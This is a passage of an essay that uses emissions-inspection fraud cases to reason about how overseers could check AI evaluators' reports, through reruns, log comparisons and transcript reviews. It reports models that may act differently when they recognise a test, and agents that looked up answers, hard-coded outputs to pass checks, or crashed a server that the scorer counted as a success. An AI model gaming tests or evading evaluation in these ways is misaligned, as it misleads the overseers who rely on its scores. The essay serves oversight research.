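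The overseer can check most of these. It can rerun the tasks with the evaluator's exact prompts and limits, ask the developer to confirm the version, and have one grader mark the answers from both runs. If the gap remains, the evaluator should have to produce its original transcripts.

Repeating the test with exactly the evaluator's method, however, can confirm that the evaluator reported its result truthfully, but not that it tried hard enough. For the model described earlier, which solved 12 percent of its tasks with a bare prompt and 25 percent with good tools, a rerun with the bare prompt would give about 12 percent again. To detect laxity, the overseer has to repeat the test with its own best elicitation. It should do both, because a gap that appears only with the better method suggests lax work, while one that appears with the evaluator's own method suggests a false report or a technical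 fault.

An overseer that copied Gujarat's accuracy bonus would have to base it on a rerun with strong elicitation. Paying evaluators for matching a rerun by their own method would reward weak tests as long as they were repeatable. Evaluators would reasonably object, though, if the overseer had more time or better access than they did.

A matching rerun also doesn't prove that the evaluator ran the test. If a model can't solve any of the tasks, an evaluator can guess that and correctly report zero successes without testing it. Backchecks in Gujarat could expose invented readings because the true ones varied so much from plant to plant, but a rerun is much less likely to expose an invented result for a weak model.

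Bunching could still help an overseer decide which evaluations to rerun first. If developers treat a model as dangerous once it solves 20 percent of the tasks, an evaluator whose results keep coming out at 17, 18 or 19 percent deserves a closer look. There are too few evaluations for the pattern alone to prove anything.

### Repeated AI tests so far

No overseer appears to backcheck AI evaluators routinely. The known repeat evaluations mostly concern developers' own claims, and they show how hard it can be to explain why two results differ.

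In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems created by Epoch AI. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got about 10 percent. If OpenAI used the earlier set of 180 problems and Epoch AI used the later set of 290, the difference between the scores has a z of more than 4, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better supporting software or a different version of the problem set. The released model also differed from the one that OpenAI had tested in December. Any of these differences could account for much of the gap without anyone having lied.

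In the same month, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick came second on LMArena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version the public could download ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. Meta had disclosed that the submitted version was experimental, but readers who saw only the ranking could easily have missed this.

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in the summer of 2025. Each used its own safety tests, with some of the other company's safeguards relaxed. This gave each company a second opinion on its models and revealed differences that a single developer might have overlooked. Anthropic found, for example, that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. But the exercise was not a backcheck, because neither company was repeating a test that an outside evaluator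 had reported. Both companies also had a stake in the results.

A stricter standard can change a result even when nobody disputes the original data, as the recheck of the AuditBench models showed. An overseer that wants to compare two evaluations therefore has to set the standard for success before the rerun.

Developers have promised outside testing more readily than replication. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI said it would have third parties evaluate a model's dangerous abilities if it judged that a release needed deeper testing and such testing was available and feasible. Anthropic committed in its 2025 policy to seek advice from outside experts when assessing its models. Neither company promised to let an outsider rerun a random share of the tests it had reported. The European Union's code of practice goes a little further by listing successful reproduction by independent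 third parties as one of several ways to show that an evaluation is reproducible, but a developer can choose another.

### When the product recognises the test

All these methods assume that a product behaves the same way in the test as in ordinary use, but Volkswagen's diesel cars did not. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University fitted three diesel cars with portable analysers and drove them on American roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Passat 5 to 20 times. Both cars met the limit when tested on rollers in a laboratory.

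The US Environmental Protection Agency explained the difference in September 2015. Volkswagen had installed software that monitored the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the emission controls fully on when these matched the official test, and made them less effective on the road. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

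The laboratories had done nothing wrong, and the cars would have passed however many times an overseer correctly repeated the tests. The researchers discovered the problem by measuring the cars on the road. An AI model that behaves differently when it recognises a test could likewise pass every exact repeat of that test, so an overseer also needs evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

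## Finding fraud in inspection databases

Undercover visits and roadside tests need people on site and reach only a small share of inspections. But most inspection programmes also store every test result in a central database, which an overseer can search for patterns that honest testing would rarely produce. This is called anomaly detection. It covers every station and takes little effort to repeat.

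### Why onboard diagnostics exposed more cheating

An exhaust sample doesn't identify the car it came from, so a record produced by clean piping looks like any other. According to a 2011 EPA alert, fraudulent inspectors therefore had to be "caught in the act" by undercover agents or by surveillance of the station.

With onboard diagnostics, the inspector types in the car's details, but the car's computer also sends data, which on many cars includes the vehicle identification number, a code unique to that car. If the inspector plugs the reader into another car, the typed details may not match the downloaded data. Even without an identification number, software can compare the download with earlier ones from the same car or with what that model normally sends.

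Several kinds of pattern can point to fraud, but each can also have an innocent cause.

| Pattern in the records | How fraud can cause it | How honest testing can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| The downloaded data don't match the car on the certificate | The inspector plugged in another car, or a device that imitates one | A typing error, or a replacement computer in the car |
| Different cars have almost identical readings | One clean car stood in for several dirty ones | Similar cars from one company arrived together |
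| A station reports more tests than it has time for | No cars were there | A clock was wrong, or several inspectors shared one login |
| A station passes more cars than expected | The inspector passes faulty cars | The customers look after their cars |

Pass rates are usually the weakest of these signals. California's stations failed 8.5 percent of about 11.3 million first tests in 2025, according to the California Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Smog Check Executive Summary Report* (2025). At that rate, a station that tests 1,500 cars a year should fail about 128. Even if the mix of cars never changed, chance would make that number vary between about 106 and 149 in 19 years out of 20, so a station that sold ten false passes a year could easily go unnoticed.

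### The first prosecutions

The EPA's alert describes cases from five states. In Nevada, ten inspectors had each issued as many as 780 fraudulent certificates between November 2007 and early 2009, and courts convicted all ten. In Missouri, the State Highway Patrol searched its database and found cars that two inspectors at a tyre dealer had falsely passed by connecting the equipment to another car. Both inspectors pleaded guilty.

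Three inspectors at a garage in College Park, Georgia, used the same method to issue more than 1,400 false certificates in five months. They charged $100 to $125 for a test that normally cost $20, so they took in at least $140,000. Many of the cars had already failed a test. One of the three went to prison for two years.

In North Carolina, investigators seized a simulator that technicians at a car dealership had bought on the internet. A simulator imitates a car's computer, so an inspector can use it to cheat without a clean car.

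These cases show that database evidence can lead to convictions. They don't establish how reliable that evidence is, because the alert doesn't report how many suspicious records turned out to be innocent or how much fraud the searches missed.

### California blocks suspicious certificates

In March 2015 California made stations use a new inspection system based on onboard diagnostics for cars from model year 2000 onwards. Stations had already tried the system for more than a year, with little evidence of fraud. By summer 2015, some were using simulators or other cars in place of the car being inspected. The Bureau of Automotive Repair didn't recognise the extent of the fraud until 2017, when it ran new software on its old records.

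Since February 2017, the software has also checked tests before the station can issue a certificate. If the data differ too much from what the bureau expects for that car, the system fails the car, and no ordinary station can certify it until a "referee" station, part of a separate state network, has inspected it.

By mid-2020 the bureau had blocked more than 27,000 certificates. Only about half of the cars later received one. The bureau thinks the others were probably off the road, out of the state, or driving with expired or improper registrations. Such a low share is what one would expect if many of the cars were faulty, but some owners may have found the extra inspection too much trouble.

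The bureau also used the data to punish stations. Between 2016 and 2019 it sent 987 cases based only on inspection data to the state's attorney general. By the time of its 2020 report, these had led to 663 revoked licences and 99 suspensions or probations. Station owners and inspectors could contest the charges at a hearing.

Roadside tests suggest that the Bureau of Automotive Repair was mostly pursuing the right stations. The bureau reported that in 2018 and 2019, after adjusting for model year, 28 percent of cars last certified by stations that later lost their licences failed at the roadside, compared with 14 percent of cars last certified by stations in good standing. Some of those stations had lost their licences after ordinary investigations, so the comparison doesn't test the software alone.

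### Texas had the data but acted slowly

Texas had a similar database, but no software to stop suspicious stations automatically. One morning in January 2023, reporters watched a small Dallas garage called Upscale Inspection for 75 minutes and saw no cars go in or out. State records listed 23 inspections at the garage in that time, about one every three minutes. On a second visit, the reporters again saw no cars, while the garage recorded 21 inspections.

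NBC 5's *Investigators Believe Millions of Texas Cars Were Never Checked for Safety* reports that the state suspended the garage's licence a day after the reporters asked about it. A state audit then found 882 clean scans, some from early to mid-December. The evidence had been in the database for more than a month while the garage kept operating.

Another Dallas business, Central Inspection Station, reported more than 89,000 inspections in 2021 from a single garage stall. At one point it reported about 450 a day, which would be one every 96 seconds over a 12-hour day. The state had suspended one of its inspectors for clean scanning hundreds of cars in 2019, but took no action against the station. The station closed in 2022, after reporting more than 265,000 inspections in three years. The man listed as its owner told NBC 5 that someone had stolen his name.

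The delay was partly organisational. The state's environmental agency owned the emissions database, while its public safety department policed the stations. Both confirmed that the database had no automatic warnings, so someone had to analyse the records by hand. The public safety department acted against more than 270 stations in the autumn of 2022, but each could keep issuing certificates until an investigator reached its case.

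Jose Escribano, who led a team of county investigators, estimated that as many as five million cars a year were on Texas roads with fraudulent inspections. He based this on the share of emissions inspections that showed his team's warning signs. Nobody had confirmed most of these cases individually, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how often honest inspections show the same signs. The environmental agency told NBC 5 that it could not say how common fake inspections were.

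### One clean car for several certificates in Mexico City

An overseer can sometimes detect substituted cars without onboard data. Mexico City's inspection centres were still measuring exhaust in 2003, and they seemed well supervised. Officials made unannounced visits to check the equipment, and every centre had cameras whose video was public. The computer recorded readings directly, so technicians could not type in false ones.

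But technicians typed in each car's details, so a bribed technician could measure a clean "donor" car twice and record the second reading under the details of a dirty one. In 2002, newspaper reporters took a car with excessive emissions to seven randomly chosen centres. Six gave them a certificate in return for a "tip" of $5 to $40.

Oliva (2012), in *Environmental Regulations and Corruption*, looked for donor cars in the records of 1.6 million vehicles. These seven consecutive tests come from one lane at one centre:

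| Time of test | Model year | Engine size (cc) | Carbon monoxide readings at two speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:14 | 1968 | 1,600 | 0.38, 0.53 |
| 13:19 | 1991 | 3,100 | 0.22, 0.22 |
| 13:26 | 1994 | 1,800 | 0.23, 0.22 |
| 13:34 | 1992 | 1,600 | 0.23, 0.23 |
| 13:39 | 1990 | 2,300 | 0.23, 0.23 |
| 13:50 | 1977 | 3,700 | 0.23, 0.23 |
| 13:57 | 1984 | 2,000 | 0.49, 0.86 |

The middle five cars differed greatly in age and engine size, but their readings were almost identical. The most likely explanation is that all five readings came from one car.

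To search for this pattern systematically, Oliva tested whether each reading helped to predict the next one in the same lane. In simplified form, she estimated this equation for each centre:

rᵢ = γrᵢ₋₁ + βxᵢ + error

Here rᵢ is the reading recorded for a car, rᵢ₋₁ is the reading for the car before it, and xᵢ is everything else known about the car and the test. At an honest centre, γ should be zero, because one customer's exhaust is unrelated to the next customer's. If technicians reuse donor cars, γ will be positive.

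Honest tests could also produce similar readings in a row, for instance if a machine were badly calibrated or a company brought in several of its cars. Oliva therefore adjusted for the car's make, age, size and mileage, the testing lane, the week and the time of day. She also adjusted for readings from neighbouring lanes, since cars that arrived together would usually have spread across the lanes.

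She combined the results for four gases and found significant evidence of donor cars at 63 of the 80 centres. If all 80 had been honest, chance would have produced only about four such results. A second test with slightly different assumptions flagged 75 centres, so the result for at least 12 centres depends on which test is used.

Two further checks support her explanation. Consecutive readings were more alike when the tests were less than five minutes apart, as they would be if the technician had left the same car connected. At the more suspicious centres, recorded emissions were less closely correlated with the model year of the car on the certificate. The correlation with air temperature did not weaken in the same way, because the weather affects whichever car is on the machine.

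The method can identify suspicious centres, but not the individual cars that passed fraudulently. It can also miss a technician who substitutes his own car for one customer's car at a time, because no earlier reading from his car would appear in the records.

To estimate how many owners paid bribes, Oliva used the least suspicious centres to work out how often each kind of car passed an honest test. She then modelled how owners chose between an honest test, a bribe and putting off the inspection. She concluded that at least 9.6 percent of owners of older cars had paid bribes, averaging about $20. The published version (Oliva, 2015) gives the same figures. The true share may be higher, because owners of the dirtiest cars probably avoided honest centres, inflating the estimated pass rates for honest tests.

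Most centres therefore seem to have sold false passes, but most certificates were probably legitimate. An overseer that cancelled every certificate from a flagged centre would punish many drivers who had done nothing wrong.

Corruption at the centres remained a problem long afterwards. *Mexico cracks down on capital's car pollution* (2016) reports that the Mexican government announced new measures against the corruption in June 2016, three months after greater Mexico City's first air quality alert in 13 years.

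### Retesting suspicious classes in Chicago

Oliva could not go back and test the cars, but two economists who studied cheating by teachers in Chicago were able to check their suspicions. Some teachers gave pupils the answers to a standard multiple-choice exam or altered their answer sheets. From 1996 the city could put schools with low scores on probation, and cheating increased in low-achieving classes.

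Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, analysed exam results from 1993 to 2000 and looked for two signs of cheating. The first was a large gain in a class's scores that disappeared the next year, because the pupils had not really learned the material. They measured this with the formula

score = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

where the ranks run from 0 for the smallest gain in the city to 1 for the largest. A class ranked at 0.95 one year and 0.10 the next scores 1.71 out of a possible 2. A class ranked at 0.50 both times scores 0.50.

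Jacob and Levitt also looked for suspicious answers, such as a block of identical answers from many pupils, or a class that got hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Neither a large gain nor similar answers prove cheating, since a good teacher can produce a large gain and a term spent on fractions can make pupils' answers alike. In most classes the two signs were only weakly related, but among the classes with the most suspicious answers, the share with large gains that then disappeared rose sharply. From this excess, they estimated that serious cheating occurred in 4 to 5 percent of classes each year.

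They tested the method by altering real answer sheets. When they corrected six answers for half the pupils in a class, it detected the cheating less than 60 percent of the time. When they corrected three answers for a quarter of the pupils, it detected the cheating only 4 percent of the time. They also simulated a good teacher who honestly helped half the class to answer six more questions. The method wrongly flagged that class 2 percent of the time.

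In spring 2002 the city let Jacob and Levitt choose classes to retest. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes how specially trained staff gave 117 classes a different version of the exam three to four weeks after the original and guarded the answer sheets closely, so that teachers had no chance to interfere.

Of these classes, 72 had suspicious answers, and 51 of those also had unusually large gains. Anonymous tips had identified another four. For comparison, the city retested 17 classes with large gains but ordinary answers, and 24 chosen at random. The table shows the reading results, on a scale where a pupil typically gains about 15 points a year.

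| Type of class | Gain on the original exam | Change on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and large gains | 28.8 | −16.2 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | −8.8 |
| Large gains but ordinary answers | 20.6 | +0.5 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths combined) | 14.5 | −2.3 |

The most suspicious classes lost more than a year's progress in a few weeks. If the cause was pupils trying less hard on a retest that didn't count, the other classes should have dropped as well. The biggest drop among classes with large gains but ordinary answers was 7 points, and more than 80 percent of the most suspicious classes lost more than that. The difference was smaller in maths, where the most suspicious classes lost 10.7 points and those with large gains but ordinary answers lost 3.3.

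The city opened investigations into 29 classes. Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case in the previous ten years in which it had disciplined anyone for this kind of cheating. But the city could afford to retest no more than 120 classes, and they estimated that cheating occurred in about 200 each year.

The method had not flagged any of the four classes named in the anonymous tips, yet their reading scores fell by 6.8 points on average. Four classes are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that an overseer should follow up tips even when the data look normal. In the retests, getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong predicted a drop in scores much better than the other patterns in the answers.

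### Judging a station by the next inspection

California similarly gives each station and inspector a "follow-up pass rate" score, based on how the cars they certified do at their next inspection, normally two years later. If a station passes a car with a serious fault, the car will probably fail next time unless someone repairs it. Stations get higher scores if their cars pass more often than expected.

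The scores seem to reflect the quality of inspections. In roadside exhaust tests in 2018 and 2019, cars certified by stations scoring 0.1 or less had odds of failure more than 3.5 times as high as cars certified by stations scoring at least 0.9.

Good scores also bring in business. Stations that meet the standards of the state's voluntary STAR programme may inspect certain cars that other stations can't, including those most likely to fail. According to the Bureau of Automotive Repair, 49 percent of stations were in the programme in 2025, and they did 83 percent of the tests. This partly offsets the incentive that Hubbard found in Fresno, where strict garages lost customers.

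The main drawback is delay, because a dishonest station can issue two years of false passes before they affect its score. In 2020 the bureau said that removing a station from the STAR programme could take up to two more years, during which the station kept its STAR status. A new station has no score, so a dishonest owner could try to start again under another name. The bureau proposed keeping a new station out of the programme if its inspectors had no scores either.

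The next inspection may also be dishonest, since many drivers return to a garage that passed their car. If a lenient garage passes the same faulty car twice, the second false pass could make the first look correct. An overseer can reduce this problem by counting only cars whose next inspection is at a different garage.

### Many flagged stations may be honest

Even an accurate signal can produce more false alarms than correct ones if fraud is rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 stations are fraudulent, and that software flags 90 percent of the fraudulent stations and 5 percent of the honest ones. It will flag 45 fraudulent stations and about 48 honest ones. The chance that a flagged station is fraudulent is therefore only

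(0.05 × 0.90) ÷ (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 49 percent

The same software would be much more reliable where fraud was common.

| Fraudulent stations out of 1,000 | Fraudulent stations flagged | Honest stations flagged | Chance that a flagged station is fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 50 | 45 | 48 | 49% |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |

If 50 stations were fraudulent and an overseer closed every station the software flagged, about half of the closed stations would be honest. The software would still be useful for deciding where to look, because about one in two visits to flagged stations would reach a fraudulent one, compared with one in 20 random visits.

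The overseer could send five faulty cars undercover to each of the 93 flagged stations. If fraudulent stations pass 30 percent of these cars and honest ones pass none, the 465 visits should catch about 37 of the 45 fraudulent stations without accusing any honest ones. Sending five cars to every station would take 5,000 visits.

A second signal can also help. If it were as accurate as the first and independent of it, a station flagged by both would have a 94 percent chance of being fraudulent. But two signals may share an innocent cause. A station that serves a taxi company could have both similar readings and an unusual pass rate because it tests many cars of the same model.

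For this reason, a flag usually justifies a visit but not a penalty. California has brought cases based only on data, but those relied on much stronger evidence than an odd pass rate. From July 2019 the state blocked about 350 certificates a month, out of more than 8 million onboard diagnostics tests a year. Even if every block had been a mistake, an honest station with 1,500 tests a year would have averaged fewer than one a year.

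Dozens of mismatches at one station are very unlikely to be coincidence. They could still have an innocent cause, such as a faulty reader, so the station should have a chance to explain them before it loses its licence. An overseer can block a single suspicious certificate more quickly, because a mistake would only make an honest driver get an extra inspection, not put a station out of business.

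### How cheats adapt

Inspectors who learn what the overseer is looking for can change how they cheat. In 2002, Mexico City officials began checking additional gases to detect engines adjusted to pass the test. Signs of this tampering became less common, but the new checks couldn't detect a donor car, because its exhaust was genuine. A centre that knew about Oliva's method could also evade it by testing an honest customer's car between the donor car's two readings.

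In Chicago, changing a block of consecutive answers was both the easiest way to cheat and the easiest to detect. When Jacob and Levitt scattered six corrections per pupil across the exam for half the class, their method caught the cheating only 34 percent of the time.

An overseer can keep some of the warning signs it looks for secret. NBC 5 left out several that the Texas investigators used, to avoid helping dishonest inspectors. But an overseer usually has to show its evidence to revoke a licence, and other stations can learn from the case.

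California's campaign against simulators shows both effects. On 4 April 2018 the bureau ran an enforcement operation at about 200 stations, and suspicious tests dropped from 452 a day to 68. Most stations gave up the first generation of simulators once they knew the bureau could detect them. But the bureau also found signs of new devices and methods, which took much longer to investigate. It filed 63 cases based on data alone in 2019, down from 555 in 2017.

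A drop in flags can therefore mean that fraud has become rarer or harder to detect. To tell which, an overseer needs a measure that doesn't depend on its own software, such as random retests. In California, the share of cars failing at the roadside fell from 19 percent in 2018 to 14 percent in 2025, while the failure rate at stations stayed about the same. That suggests a real improvement, although the bureau also changed how it recruited cars for the roadside tests during that time.

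## Checking the records of an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation also leaves records, far more per test than an emissions inspection. One test of an AI agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line) can produce dozens of pages of text. But no central database collects these records, so an overseer would have to request them from whoever holds them.

| Record | Usual holder | What it can reveal | How honest work can look suspicious |
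|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Evaluator | Whether the tasks ran and the tools worked | The same crash or refusal recurs in many runs |
| Score for each task | Evaluator | Whether the total is right and repeated runs vary | The grading software has a bug |
| Timestamps | Evaluator and developer | Whether there was time for all the runs | Many runs took place at once |
| Computing bills | Evaluator and cloud company | Whether spending fits the runs claimed | The developer gave free credits |
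| Access logs | Developer | Which version answered, when and how often | The evaluator did trial runs first |
| Staff hours | Evaluator | How much work people did | AI did most of the reading |

### One report of 500 tasks

Suppose an evaluator reports that it gave a model 500 hacking tasks and ran each of them three times. The model succeeded in 276 of the 1,500 runs, or 18.4 percent, which is just under the developer's limit of 20 percent. (The numbers are invented, except where a source is named.)

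The most useful check is to compare the evaluator's transcripts with the developer's access log. If there are 1,500 transcripts with an average of 40 calls to the model each, the log should show about 60,000 calls. If it shows only 6,000, the evaluator may have run a tenth of the evaluation and invented the rest. Or it may have made the other calls through a second account or a cloud company, so the overseer should ask about this before accusing anyone.

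Totals can also be too high. According to METR (2026), attackers stole one of its API keys in March 2026 and used up a substantial amount of credit. A thief's calls could raise the total enough to hide tests that the evaluator never ran. Matching individual runs is safer. The overseer could pick 30 transcripts at random and ask the developer to find the corresponding calls. If the evaluator had invented a tenth of its transcripts, the sample would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one of the fakes. The log should also show which version of the model answered and whether its safety filters were on.

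An overseer can use timestamps to check whether a test lasted long enough for the work reported. If a run generates 20,000 tokens (word fragments) and the model produces 80 per second, the run lasts at least 250 seconds. All 1,500 runs would then take at least 104 hours one after another, or about ten hours if the developer allowed ten at once. An evaluator limited to ten runs at once can't have finished in three hours. An overseer who doesn't know how many runs the developer allowed at once can conclude little from a short test, because evaluators can use hundreds of machines at the same time.

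Published costs provide a rough check on an evaluator's spending. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) ran 21,730 agent tests for about $40,000, an average of $1.84 each. At that price, 1,500 runs would cost about $2,800. But the average cost of running a whole set of tasks ranged from $13 for one set to more than $450 for another. A bill of $1,000 or $10,000 for 1,500 runs would therefore prove nothing, though the evaluator would need to explain a bill of $20. An evaluator with free credits may have no bill.

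The overseer can also look for repeated transcripts, much as Oliva looked for repeated exhaust readings in Mexico City. Two runs of the same task usually differ in wording and order of steps, unless the evaluator has set the model to be as predictable as possible. Long identical passages in runs of different tasks are more suspicious, but a broken tool can produce the same error message hundreds of times. That would point to laxity rather than fraud, since the evaluator should have noticed the errors.

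Scores should vary between runs as well, by an amount that depends on the tasks. If a model always solves the same 92 tasks and never any others, it will score exactly 92 in every round. Suppose instead that it solved 52 tasks in all three rounds and another 120 in only one round each, which also makes 276 successes. If chance decided in which round each of those 120 successes came, the probability of exactly 92 in every round would be

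120! ÷ (40! × 40! × 40! × 3¹²⁰) ≈ 0.7 percent

Three identical totals would then suggest that someone chose the total before filling in the tasks. A forger who knows this can easily vary the totals.

A score of 18.4 percent is close to the limit, but one report isn't enough to show that scores cluster there. Even several such scores might have an innocent explanation, since a developer may weaken a model's dangerous abilities until it just passes and publish only the final result.

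The runs that the evaluator left out are more revealing. Suppose the developer's log contains 1,620 complete runs, and the evaluator says it discarded 120 because of technical faults. If faults struck at random, about 22 of the discarded runs should be successes. If 60 are, the evaluator has discarded successes much more often than failures, and counting all the runs would raise the score to 20.7 percent, over the limit. New York's garages could use aborted emissions tests in the same way. The overseer can make this check only if the evaluator has to keep the transcripts of discarded runs.

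Staff time sheets can help check claims about effort. If the report says that people read all 1,500 transcripts, and each took 15 minutes, the reading alone needed 375 hours. A time sheet showing 40 hours would contradict the report. If the evaluator claims two weeks of elicitation, the developer's log should show that it tried different prompts before the final runs, though it may have developed them on an earlier model. Neither the time sheets nor the log can show whether the work was done well.

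### What reviews of real transcripts have found

Evaluators already review transcripts on a large scale, mostly to check their own tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts. One person spending ten minutes on each transcript would need about 27 working weeks to read them all. The institute found refusals, faulty tool use and typical ways models went wrong.

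Reviewers increasingly use language models to read transcripts. In Docent, a tool from the research lab Transluce, a reviewer describes a behaviour and a language model searches the transcripts for it. Kapoor and colleagues used Docent on 1,634 transcripts from three sets of tasks. In eight cases, the agent had found the answer online instead of working it out. Other agents wrote programs that returned a plausible fixed answer to pass the checks. In about 40 percent of failed tasks, the agent ran into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file.

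The researchers checked a sample of the flagged transcripts by hand. This check can show how many flags were false, but not how much Docent missed.

In late 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its old test logs with a similar tool, and staff confirmed each case of successful cheating. On 40 hacking tasks from past competitions, CAISI found that GPT-5 had looked up a solution online in three cases and o3 in one. On 498 programming tasks, o3 twice copied the fix from a newer version of the software, and o4-mini passed five tasks with changes that satisfied the checks without properly fixing the bug. In another test, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a particular weakness in a server, but it instead flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding, and the scoring software counted this as a success.

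CAISI warns that spot checks may miss such rare behaviour. A reviewer who read 50 randomly chosen transcripts from o3's 498 programming transcripts would have had about a 19 percent chance of seeing at least one of the two cases of copying. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a guide to building review tools that CAISI has since worked on with the UK institute and other evaluators.

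When checking a test for dangerous abilities, an overseer with limited time should look first for refusals and broken tools, which lower the model's score and can cause a false pass. Cheating by the model raises its score, so it leads to a false fail, if anything.

These reviews found faults in tests and models, but none looked for or found a dishonest evaluator. The reviewers were examining their own tests, so they had no reason to suspect that anyone had invented the transcripts.

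### Honest records with errors

An outsider can learn a good deal from an evaluator's published records alone. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) rechecked the published results of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and a second project without running any AI model.

One test on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard required agents to change flight bookings for a simulated customer. Nine models took it with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its instructions and tools), one written for the test and one for general use. On 41 of the 50 tasks, the general scaffold's success rate was 13 percentage points lower. Liu found that the grading software ran only if the conversation ended in a particular way, and that ungraded runs were recorded as failures. The software had graded 98 percent of the runs with the specialised scaffold but only 51 percent of those with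 the general one. When Liu graded the remaining runs by the test's own rules, the general scaffold's success rate rose from 30 to 43 percent and the gap disappeared.

In a test for dangerous abilities, the same error could make a model look much safer than it is. A reader of the scores couldn't have noticed the error, because ungraded runs and failed runs both appear as zero. The project's own review had found a different problem in this test: examples from the tasks had leaked into a third scaffold's instructions.

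Liu's other findings show that odd records can have causes other than fraud. The project had counted the cost of some calls twice, so the recorded cost was exactly double the true amount in 70 of the 134 leaderboard runs that had logs. The average of $1.84 per test may be too high as a result. In 68 percent of 2,334 records from the airline test, the list of the agent's actions also included actions by the grading software. In 58 of these records, the agent had used no tools, yet the record showed the complete correct solution.

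These were bugs, though an overseer might well have taken them for padded bills and forged solutions. The people running the leaderboard reproduced all three within about five weeks of Liu's report. They added warnings to the website but had not corrected the archived numbers by early November 2026.

### Too few reports to know what is normal

California's software can detect unusual inspections by comparing them with millions of ordinary ones. AI evaluations provide much less data for comparison. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analysed 29,923 agent runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covering 54 models and nine sets of tasks. Only nine models had attempted all nine sets, and many combinations of model, scaffold and tasks were missing because agent tests are expensive. These were also public tests of general ability, mostly with less at stake than a safety evaluation.

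Finished reports are much rarer. METR's updates for 2026, up to early November, include eight assessments of companies: four reviews of risk reports, two tests of models before release, and two attempts to get past a company's internal monitoring of its AI agents. Someone looking for unusual test scores would have just two, for models from different developers.

Statistics can show how little that is. Suppose an overseer has n comparable scores with mean m and standard deviation s, and that honest scores follow a bell curve. A new score x is unusual at the 95 percent level if

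|x − m| > t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where t comes from a standard table and is larger when n is small. With thousands of earlier scores, a new one is unusual if it lies about 2 standard deviations from the mean. With eight, it must lie 2.5 away, which would still be workable. With two, it must lie nearly 16 away. If the two earlier scores were 10 and 14 percent, even a score of 50 percent wouldn't count as unusual.

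The scores are also seldom comparable, because a change from one report to the next may be due to a new model, new tasks or better elicitation. Honest evaluators' scores would therefore vary widely even if there were more evaluators. If fraud is rare, most alarms would be false, as they are with inspection stations.

Checking the records within one report is more promising, and the overseer doesn't need other evaluators' reports to do it. A report on 1,500 runs contains tens of thousands of calls, enough for the overseer to spot repeated text, impossible times or a strange choice of discarded runs. But these checks can catch only a forger who is careless about details.

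### Forged transcripts and records held by others

A language model can write plausible fake transcripts that include mistakes, error messages and a different path to the answer each time. An evaluator could also commit the AI version of clean piping by running all the tasks on a weaker model and putting the stronger model's name on the results. Every transcript would then be genuine apart from the model's name.

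Forging transcripts might save an evaluator little on computing, because writing a long false transcript also takes a language model. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average cost, 1,500 real runs would cost less than 1 percent of even the low estimate for a basic audit. A dishonest evaluator would save mainly on skilled staff, who have to build the tasks, improve the prompts and study the failures, and would also avoid the risk of a result the client dislikes. Overseers should therefore worry at least as much about real but half-hearted tests, because the records of those tests are genuine.

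The strongest check compares the evaluator's records with records that someone else holds, such as the developer's log, which would not match invented transcripts or transcripts from a weaker model. The overseer should collect both sets separately, before either side knows which runs the overseer will ask about.

The comparison fails if the developer and the evaluator collude. The developer can alter its log to fit the report, or the evaluator can make the totals match at little cost by sending the real model thousands of meaningless calls. A cloud company that rented out the machines for the test could provide a third set of records, and it has less interest in the result. Its bills would show that machines were running, though not necessarily what they were doing. But some developers run their own data centres or belong to a company that sells cloud services. An overseer that suspects collusion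 needs records that neither company could have altered afterwards.

### Scoring evaluators by later incidents

An overseer could also judge an evaluator by what later happens with the models it has passed. California scores stations by how their cars do at the next inspection, but AI models have no such inspection, so the overseer would have to count incidents. This would be the hardest check to cheat, because it depends on what the models do rather than what anyone has written about them.

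Serious harm is rare, so this method is slow to distinguish careful evaluators from lax ones. Suppose 2 percent of the models a careful evaluator passes cause a serious incident within a year, compared with 6 percent for a lax evaluator. If each passes eight models, the careful evaluator has an 85 percent chance of a year without incidents, and the lax one still has a 61 percent chance.

To tell careful evaluators from lax ones reliably, the overseer would need to follow about 130 models per evaluator. It could set the limit at six incidents, which a careful evaluator would reach by bad luck about 5 percent of the time and a lax one about 80 percent of the time. At eight models a year per evaluator, following 130 would take about 16 years, and the evaluator's staff and methods would have changed long before then.

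An incident also may not be the evaluator's fault. The developer may have removed a safeguard after the test, or nobody may have asked the evaluator to look for that kind of harm. A popular model will cause more incidents than an obscure one with the same faults. Incidents inside a company may never become public.

The overseer could get faster results from smaller discoveries by counting how often users and other evaluators quickly find a fault in a released model that the evaluator was hired to find but missed. Some of these misses will be honest mistakes, but a fault that several outsiders find in the first week, using tools the evaluator also had, would be harder to excuse.

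### The redactions in METR's assessment

Most of these checks need records that only the evaluator or the developer has, so readers of a published report can usually run very few of them, even when the evaluator has been unusually open about its work.

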